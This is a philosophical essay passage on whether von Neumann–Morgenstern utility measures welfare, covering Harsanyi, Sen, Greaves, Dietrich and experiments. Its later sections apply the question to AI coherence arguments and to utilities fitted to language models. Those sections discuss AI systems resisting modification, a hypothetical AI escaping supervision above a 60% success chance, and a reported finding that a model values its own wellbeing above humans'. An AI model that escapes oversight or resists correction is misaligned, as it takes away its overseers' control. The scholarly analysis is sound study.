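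Broome and Mathias Risse also defended *u* with an argument from measurement theory, the study of what entitles us to represent things by numbers. Weymark had pointed out that the squares of the job-seeker's expected utilities rank lotteries in the same order as the expected utilities themselves. But lotteries have more structure than a ranking, since we can mix two of them to make a third. Broome and Risse argued that *u* reflects this mixing, because the utility of an even mixture is the average of the two lotteries' utilities, while the squares do not. A comparison with length shows why this might matter. The numbers 2, 4 and 8 rank rods of one, two and three metres correctly, but we prefer 1, 2 and 3 because those numbers add up when we lay rods end to end.

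Weymark granted Broome and Risse's point in 2005, but denied that it provides a normatively compelling reason to treat utility as cardinal. The job-seeker, for example, agrees that the tolerable job is worth the same as a 60% chance of the ideal one, but can still wonder whether it is 60% as good. Sen wanted someone to explain how mixing lotteries is connected with how good things are, a connection less obvious than the one between laying rods end to end and length.

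Broome had another proposal, which Weymark showed to rely on strength of preference as well as the vNM axioms. Fleurbaey and Mongin discuss a bridge of this sort between gambles and strength of preference, which requires that

½u(x) + ½u(y) ≥ ½u(z) + ½u(w) exactly when v(x) − v(z) ≥ v(w) − v(y).

The condition is that an even chance of x or y is at least as good as an even chance of z or w exactly when the step from z to x is at least as large as the step from y to w. The cautious job-seeker violates it by preferring the tolerable job to an even chance of the ideal job or none, although the possible gain is 64 units of satisfaction and the possible loss only 36. Fleurbaey and Mongin think a defence of Harsanyi that relies on this condition begs the question, because the condition comes too close to assuming that *u* and *v* agree.

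### Whether "well-being" ever had a definite scale

Greaves turns Broome's doubt into a claim about language. She thinks that "well-being", as utilitarians used the word before the 1940s, probably didn't refer to any one quantity. On her view, several quantities fitted the word equally well, and they all put a person's possible lives in the same order but differed in the size of the steps between them. She compares this to a team storing cubic packages, where one member asks whether a package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. Everybody knows what "bigger" means for cubes, but ordinary usage doesn't settle whether "twice as big" refers to the side, the area of a face or the volume, so the question has no answer.

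Greaves compares Harsanyi with the writers of physics textbooks. Newtonians believed both that an object's mass doesn't depend on its speed and that mass times velocity gives momentum. In special relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Rest mass doesn't depend on speed, but it is relativistic mass that gives momentum when multiplied by velocity. The philosopher Hartry Field argued that when Newtonians said "mass", they didn't refer to either quantity in particular. A modern textbook that defines "mass" as rest mass therefore makes an imprecise word precise without changing the subject. Greaves thinks Harsanyi could have defended himself the same way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had also compared utility with temperature, which people could only rank as hotter or colder until physicists learned to build thermometers.

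This concedes a good deal to Ellsberg, since the theorem doesn't show that *u* is the quantity Jevons and Marshall had in mind. Greaves only denies that they had in mind some other definite quantity that *u* fails to measure. If they did, Sen's question is a good one. Harsanyi's premises then imply that weighted utilitarianism is true if *u* and well-being share a scale, and false if they don't.

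Greaves's defence depends on how much ordinary usage had already settled about welfare. Her own rule is that a new definition may sharpen a word but must not make anything true that was clearly false before. For example, nobody may define "the eradication of poverty" as possession of a powerful particle accelerator and then claim to have eradicated poverty. Suppose it was already clear to everybody, in the ordinary sense of the words, that going from a tolerable job to an ideal one would improve the job-seeker's life more than going from no job to a tolerable one. Then *u* could not define the scale of welfare, because it makes the step from no job the larger. Frisch, Lange and Alt thought that people make such comparisons all the time.

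Greaves calls her conclusion tentative and the word only "somewhat" indeterminate, and the evidence probably supports no stronger claim. Ordinary usage surely settles that a starving person gains more from a first meal than from a third, but it may not settle whether the tolerable job is 36% or 40% of the way from no job to the ideal one.

Her view also has an awkward consequence for utilitarians. In the earlier example, if *u* measures well-being, giving both job-seekers the tolerable job (option X) produces more total well-being than giving one the ideal job and the other none (option Y). If *v* measures it, option X produces less. So if the word "well-being" was indeterminate between *u* and *v*, Bentham's principle didn't recommend either option. Sen could also define well-being as *v* and report that Harsanyi's premises refute utilitarianism for cautious people. Greaves would regard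 this as Harsanyi's result in different words, which is why she calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup".

### Starting from a utilitarian ranking

Fleurbaey and Mongin accept Sen's separate scale, *v*, and show that *u* and *v* must agree if a ranking by total *v* extends to lotteries on Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose Ann gains 10 units of *v* and Bob loses 10. A utilitarian is indifferent to the change. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of vNM utilities, so Ann's gain and Bob's loss must also cancel out in weighted *u*. If Bob always falls from 50 to 40, Ann's weighted *u* must rise by the same amount whether she goes from 0 to 10 or from 60 to 70, because it offsets the same loss. Equal steps in *v* are therefore equal steps in *u*, and the two scales can differ only in their zero and unit.

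The argument requires that Ann's welfare and Bob's can vary independently. With private goods they can, since throwing away part of Ann's share doesn't affect Bob. If everything is a public good, such as clean air, they can only if Ann and Bob have different tastes.

Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that Harsanyi's argument was incomplete but not flawed, and they see two ways to resist it. One is to deny that the extension to lotteries has anything to do with utilitarianism, but they know of no utilitarian who would say that. The other, which they take more seriously, is to reject the vNM axioms for society or the Pareto condition on its merits.

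### Scales that leave the attitude to risk open

Stefánsson and Bradley admit that complaints like the gambler's might be meaningless unless someone can measure utility without assuming anything about attitudes to risk. Their method extends Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people attach values to propositions, such as "I win 100 dollars" and "I have a 50% chance of winning 100 dollars". The value of the chance needn't lie halfway between the values of winning and not winning, and can be lower for somebody who dislikes risk. The scale comes from the person's degrees of belief. If a proposition could come true in several ways, its value is the average of their values, weighted by how likely the person thinks each is.

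A follower of Broome might reply that this only moves the neutrality elsewhere. The person may be cautious about objective chances, but the scale still relies on averaging over whatever the person is unsure of.

Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, tries to extract a separate welfare scale from the evidence that von Neumann and Morgenstern used, a ranking of lotteries. The starting point is that welfare and the attitude to risk both shape *u*. (Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What’s in a u?*, similarly treat the attitude to "pure risk" as independent of the marginal utility of money.) A flattening utility curve for wealth may reflect diminishing returns, a dislike of risks to welfare, or both. It could even mean that extra dollars add more and more welfare to somebody who dislikes such risks intensely. Bernoulli's hypothesis selects one of these explanations by assumption. Dietrich makes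 three other assumptions:

- Constant attitude to risk: if every possible result of a lottery improves by the same amount of welfare, then so does the certain level of welfare that is as good as the lottery. For example, if an even chance of 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4, an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as 2.4.
- Full range: every level of welfare, however high or low, occurs in some situation.
- Normalisation: at a reference point, such as the poverty line, welfare is 0 and small improvements add welfare at a rate of 1.

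Neutrality about risks to welfare is a special case of a constant attitude. In general, the first assumption implies that welfare is

W = log(ρu + 1)/ρ,

where ρ is negative for people who are cautious about welfare and positive for people who like risking it. (When ρ is 0, W is simply *u*.) The full-range assumption fixes ρ. If *u* has a ceiling, ρ must be −1 divided by the ceiling, because only then does W keep rising without limit as *u* approaches it. If *u* has a floor instead, ρ is −1 divided by the floor, and if *u* has neither, ρ is 0.

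Suppose two people's utilities for wealth *x*, in multiples of the poverty line, are 1 − 1/*x* and 2(√*x* − 1). The first curve has a ceiling of 1, so ρ is −1, and the second has a floor of −2, so ρ is ½. The formula gives W = log *x* for both. Economists often use curves of this family, and Dietrich shows that they all imply the same logarithmic welfare. The first person is more averse to risk than the second, but by this analysis they have the same welfare at any given level of wealth.

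Dietrich thus shows that a ranking of lotteries can yield a cardinal scale other than *u*. But a constant attitude to risk is a strong assumption, and the cautious job-seeker's attitude isn't constant. With *u* = √*v*, an even chance of 0 or 64 units is worth 16 for certain. Adding 36 units to both results raises that value to 64, not the 52 that constancy requires. The job-seeker satisfies every vNM axiom but becomes less cautious as welfare rises. If *v* could take any positive value, Dietrich's formula would give log *v* as this person's welfare and classify a cautious person as fond of risk. Dietrich derives constancy from two principles, that people are consistent over time and that they care only about gains and losses from their current level of welfare. The job-seeker could reasonably reject the second.

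If people are equally cautious about welfare, adding up their vNM utilities gives priority to the worse off, as it did with the two job-seekers, so on Dietrich's scale Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism. A utilitarian who wants to add up W instead has to decide what to do about risk. Dietrich considers three rules, each of which has a cost when people are not neutral about risks to welfare:

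| Rule | How it ranks lotteries | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante utilitarianism | Finds the certain welfare that is as good as the lottery for each person, then adds | The vNM axioms for society |
| Ex-post utilitarianism | Adds up everyone's expected welfare | The Pareto condition |
| Risk-impartial utilitarianism | Adds up welfare in each outcome, then applies people's average attitude to risk to the total | The Pareto condition |

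Dietrich proposes the risk-impartial rule because it doesn't impose risk neutrality on a society of cautious people. But the rule obeys the vNM axioms without maximising a weighted sum of vNM utilities, so by Harsanyi's theorem it must sometimes go against what everyone prefers.

### Comparing gambles with judged strength of preference

If people's reports of how strongly they prefer things are evidence of *v*, experiments can test whether *u* and *v* agree. From the 1970s, decision theorists compared judged strength of preference with utility inferred from gambles, and some found that the two differed. But utilities inferred from different kinds of gamble also differed for the same person, by about as much. Other proposals for measuring *v* without gambles include Francis Edgeworth's use of barely noticeable differences in 1881, Bernard van Praag's survey questions about welfare in the 1960s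 and Daniel Kahneman's "experienced utility" in the 1990s.

In *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) attributed the problem to how people treat probabilities. According to Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people choose as if some probabilities were higher or lower than they are. The researchers interviewed 50 economics students at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan and used the answers of 47.

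Each student first compared two gambles. One offered a one-third chance of 5,000 francs (about 850 dollars) and 2,000 otherwise. The other offered a one-third chance of some larger sum and 1,000 otherwise. The larger sum at which the student was indifferent between the gambles then replaced the 5,000 francs in the next comparison. Six rounds gave a series of sums separated by equal steps in utility. Because the probabilities are the same in every round, the steps are equal however a student weights those probabilities.

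The students then built a second series without gambles. Starting from the first step, they repeatedly looked for a sum they preferred to the last one by the same margin. The two series didn't differ significantly at any point, with p-values between 0.118 and 0.211.

For 34 of the students, the researchers also found the certain sums that were worth as much as various gambles. With a one-third chance of the better prize, expected utility theory produced a curve that agreed with the other two. With a two-thirds chance it did not, and the hypothesis that all four curves were the same failed clearly (p = 0.001). Earlier studies had found that people treat a chance of one third roughly as it is, but a chance of two thirds as if it were about 0.51. Correcting for this lowers the utilities considerably:

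| Certain sum worth as much as | Utility before correction | Utility after correction |
|---|---|---|
| A two-thirds chance of the top sum, otherwise the bottom one | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| A two-thirds chance of the sum in the first row, otherwise the bottom one | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| A two-thirds chance of the top sum, otherwise the sum in the first row | 0.89 | 0.76 |

After the correction, the four curves no longer differed significantly (p = 0.6).

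This striking result calls for some caution. The choices were hypothetical, because the sums were too large to pay out, and the researchers applied the same average correction to everyone. Finding no significant difference among 47 people also does not prove that the scales are equal. In the fitted curves, the series from gambles ends at about 26,800 francs and the one from strength of preference at about 30,200. When students adjusted probabilities instead of sums, the correction made the disagreement worse. The researchers suspected a bias in how people answer such questions.

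If the match holds up, economists could use choices among gambles to estimate how strongly people prefer one sum of money to another. This would help Harsanyi only a little, because the utility that matches is not vNM utility. The students violated expected utility theory, and the match appeared only when the researchers attributed part of their caution to how they weighted probabilities. When the researchers analysed the two-thirds gambles as von Neumann and Morgenstern would have, gambles and strength of preference gave different scales. The students' preferences about money may also be a poor guide to how well their lives would go. And correcting for probability weighting would not help with someone like the cautious job-seeker, who does not weight probabilities and whose caution is all in *u*.

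## What the distinction does to arguments about the goals of AI systems

Ellsberg's article doesn't discuss artificial intelligence, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has since become part of a well-known argument that advanced AI systems will be dangerous. People who discuss that argument often talk about utility, and if utility isn't satisfaction or welfare, some of what they say might be wrong.

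### The coherence argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable system won't follow a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another strategy open to it.
2. A system whose preferences violate the vNM axioms is liable to follow such strategies, so a capable system's preferences will satisfy the axioms.
3. By the theorem, an observer can then represent the system as maximising expected utility.
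4. Such a system will pursue its goals in dangerous ways, for example by gathering resources and resisting attempts to change it, since both help with almost any goal.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for the first three steps in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Holding a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onions and back to mushrooms. They end up with the slice they started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky concludes from many results of this kind that an agent that doesn't waste things it wants must act as if it attached consistent numbers to them. The fourth step comes more from Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI systems with goals will turn those goals into utility functions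 and then protect the functions from modification.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the second step. The vNM theorem isn't about bad strategies, so the step relies on separate arguments about traders who exploit inconsistent agents, and Thornley thinks these fail for the completeness axiom. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. They aren't indifferent, because then the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Such a person might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and lose a dollar. But they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down, and Thornley shows that they can follow this policy without ever acting against their preferences. A commenter on Thornley's post *There are no coherence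 theorems* replied that he needs a stronger case against completeness and has to address other possible arguments for the same conclusion.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects to the last step. Any system maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the system in fact does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Even a robot that only twitches is therefore an expected utility maximiser, although it isn't trying to achieve anything. Shah accepts that people may build systems with goals, but that is a prediction about people, and no theorem about utility implies it.

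Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence can make goal-directed behaviour more likely without making it certain. Coherence also puts pressure on a system's own preferences, however an observer might interpret its behaviour. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to 7 dollars to add morning classes, then saves a dollar by agreeing to go only in the evenings. The program may have wanted exactly that sequence, but if it wants a good membership and more money for its user, it has wasted a dollar a week and has a reason to change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, but no necessity.

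### What the argument needs from utility

Ellsberg's distinction does not undermine the third step, because the theorem requires only preferences among lotteries, and a machine that felt nothing could satisfy the axioms as well as a person could.

Yudkowsky writes that utility "isn't a solid thing, a separate thing". In one of his examples, a hospital administrator named Robert wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget and doesn't care about money. If no reshuffling of the budget could save more lives, Robert's choices look as though he had put a price on a life. He might take every option that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life and refuse every one that costs more than 600,000. If there are no options in between, a price of 510,000 dollars describes his choices as well as 590,000 does. The price, which Robert may never have thought of, is a useful summary of what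 he does but not an amount of anything he cares about, and Ellsberg said much the same about *u*.

Predictions of dangerous behaviour also do not depend on *u* being welfare. Suppose an AI system can be shut down, run under supervision or run free, and its vNM utilities for these are 0, 0.6 and 1. If a failed escape means being shut down, the system will try to escape whenever its chance of success is above 60%. Supervision may give it 60% of the satisfaction that freedom would, or only 36%, with caution accounting for the higher utility, as with the job-seeker. Or the system may get no satisfaction from anything. In all three cases it behaves the same way and is equally dangerous to others.

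The distinction would matter to an engineer who tried to predict the system's gambles from how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. The engineer would be using *v* where the theorem calls for *u*. If the system were as cautious as the job-seeker, the engineer would expect it to attempt an escape at a 40% chance of success, but it would wait for a chance above 60%.

### A defence of expected utility that fails

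People sometimes defend expected utility by saying that a rational agent should value a gamble at the average of the values it places on the possible results. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a LessWrong post by Ihor, calls this "Argument 0" and rejects it as invalid. The post points out that a utility function for certain outcomes generally differs from one for lotteries. Ihor refers readers to economics textbooks for the distinction and mentions Ellsberg only in connection with his later paradox.

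The defence sounds convincing because "how much it values" can mean two things. If it means *v*, then the advice to average is Bernoulli's hypothesis turned into a rule for choosing, and the axioms don't imply it, since the cautious job-seeker satisfies them all without following that advice. If it means *u*, then the agent does value gambles at the average, but only because an observer works *u* out from the gambles the agent accepts. It would be circular to tell the job-seeker to accept a 60% chance of the ideal job on the ground that the gamble's average utility is 0.6.

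One commenter objected that averaging the first kind of utility is meaningless rather than mistaken, because those numbers are ordinal. According to the theorem, rational agents average the second kind, and in that sense they do value a gamble at the average of how much they value its results. Ihor answered that the passage described how talk of expected utility sounds to a casual listener, not what is correct.

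The commenter is right about ordinal numbers. If the three job outcomes are numbered 0, 36 and 100, a 60% chance of the ideal job averages 60, which is better than the tolerable job's 36. Numbering them 0, 99 and 100 keeps the same ranking of outcomes but makes the gamble worse than the tolerable job. Ellsberg's version of the distinction avoids this objection because the classical utility of Jevons and Marshall was cardinal, so averaging it makes sense. But the axioms don't require anyone to choose by that average.

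These objections show that expected utility theory needs a better defence, not that it is wrong. Ihor also challenges the second step of the coherence argument with a separate argument against the independence axiom. In 1988 Peter Hammond showed that independence follows if agents carry out their plans and, at each point, consider only what is still possible. Ihor would keep the first condition and drop the second. An agent that picks the best overall plan and sticks to it can violate independence, but nobody can exploit it by tempting it to switch halfway.

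Thornley replied in the comments that such an agent must at some point either act against its preferences or change them, and that changing them does not defend its original preferences. Ihor answered that an agent can care about the whole course of its wealth, and so prefer the same plan throughout. Other commenters doubted that Ihor's main example, an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth, violates independence at all, since an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth seems to make the same choices. Ihor disagreed, because the two agents choose differently when gains add up instead of compounding.

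Commenters also discussed whether AI systems that obey independence would end up with more resources than those that don't. One replied that this depends on how "more" is measured. Systems that maximise the expected amount of resources will do well if the measure is the expected amount, but a different measure would favour different systems. This seems right, and it makes competition a weaker argument for any particular way of handling risk than it first appears.

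The philosopher Lara Buchak compares a gamble to a population of one's possible future selves. Someone may care especially about the worst-off of these selves, as an egalitarian cares about the worst-off people. Sen's dispute with Harsanyi had the same structure, with people in place of possible selves. The cautious job-seeker gives priority to the unlucky selves by taking the square root of satisfaction before averaging, which breaks no axiom. Buchak's own theory goes further and gives up the independence axiom.

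### Utilities fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also tried to measure the utilities of existing AI systems. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked each model which it preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders, because the models didn't always give the same answer.

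They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the square root is 1, for instance, a language model picks the better outcome 84% of the time when the means are one unit apart and 98% of the time when they are two units apart. The spacing of the scale therefore comes from how reliably the model chooses, and gambles play no part in it. This is closer to Edgeworth's barely noticeable differences than to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

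The researchers introduced gambles afterwards to test what they call the expected utility property. They treated each lottery as another option, fitted a utility to it from the models' choices, and compared this with the average utility of its possible results. Some lotteries stated the probabilities, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. Others, such as an election that several candidates might win, required the model to estimate them. More capable models had a smaller average error on both kinds of lottery. For lotteries with unstated probabilities, the correlation between the error and a model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, was −67.6%.

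Someone who disagreed with Ellsberg would need this sort of evidence, since it compares choices among gambles with a scale built without them. But the correlation shows a trend, not the size of the errors, and it accounts for a little under half of the variation between models. The most capable models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so today's much stronger systems might come closer. Even if the two scales matched perfectly, it would be unclear whether either measured strength of preference, since almost anybody would choose 11 dollars over 10 every time, although the extra dollar hardly matters to them.

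Completeness is a problem too. When models had no clear preference, they often kept picking the same letter, A or B, whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as indifference, and found that counting it as an even split made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But a model with one of Thornley's gaps, like the person with the egg and the album, might answer the same way. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then reliably chose it.

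Mazeika and colleagues interpret the fitted numbers as the models' values, not as how well off the models are. Wellbeing appears only as one of the things the models have preferences about. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Ellsberg's distinction doesn't affect these exchange rates, because they depend only on which quantities the model treats as equally good. Squaring every positive utility, for example, would not change them. But the researchers also measured how strongly models resist changes to their values. This measure does depend on the size of the differences between utilities, because it uses the difference between two outcomes' utilities as the severity of a reversed preference.

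Later work interprets fitted utilities more boldly. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which Ren and colleagues fitted utility functions to models' choices and called the result "experienced utility". They trained linear probes to predict the utility of an interaction from the internal activations of twelve models. The probes predicted preferences with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the choices. They take this as evidence that experienced utility is more than an artifact of the text a model produces. They speak of functional wellbeing, which needn't involve consciousness.

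Ellsberg's objection applies fully here. The probes show that something inside the models tracks their choices, as we would expect in any system that chooses consistently. It doesn't follow that this is pleasure or a functional counterpart of pleasure. Likewise, a brain scan that could predict all the job-seeker's choices might recover √*v* rather than *v*.

A better test would compare choices with some other sign of welfare. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with what they did when navigating a virtual environment and choosing conversation topics. The two often matched, more closely in some models than in others. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that satisfied preferences could in principle serve as a proxy for welfare, but they are uncertain whether they measured welfare at all. Their caution seems justified,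 because a model could consistently choose what it says it prefers even if getting it isn't good for the model.

### Adding up the utilities of people and machines

If a designer wants an AI system to serve several people, someone has to decide how to combine what those people want. Yudkowsky notes that coherence leaves open how much to value somebody else's happiness compared with one's own, and that utilitarianism is a separate philosophy. A designer who accepts Harsanyi's premises will maximise a weighted sum of vNM utilities, but still has to choose the weights. If the people are cautious, the system may also pass over the option with the most total welfare, as happened with the two job-seekers.

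Including the preferences of AI systems makes this harder. With people, the dispute is about whether *u* has the same scale as welfare, and everybody agrees that there is some welfare to measure. An AI system might satisfy the axioms and have no welfare. If the designer puts everyone's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds the results, giving such a system its favourite outcome counts for as much as giving a person the ideal job, even though it benefits nobody. Shah's twitching robot also has a utility function, and hardly anyone would include it in the total. The designer could also make the opposite mistake and leave out a system whose welfare doesn't show in its choices. To avoid both mistakes, the designer needs evidence about welfare beyond the utility function.

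Mazeika and colleagues avoided adding utilities together when they tried to change a model's values. For each question, they had a language model play six citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data, who voted on which of two outcomes was better. They then trained a smaller model to choose each outcome as often as the citizens had. Its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

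Voting removes the need to compare one citizen's utility with another's, but it ignores how much each citizen cares. If five of the six citizens slightly prefer an outcome that would ruin the sixth, the trained model should choose that outcome 83% of the time. Utilities fitted to the model's choices would then show a wide gap between the two outcomes, although most of the citizens had only a slight preference.
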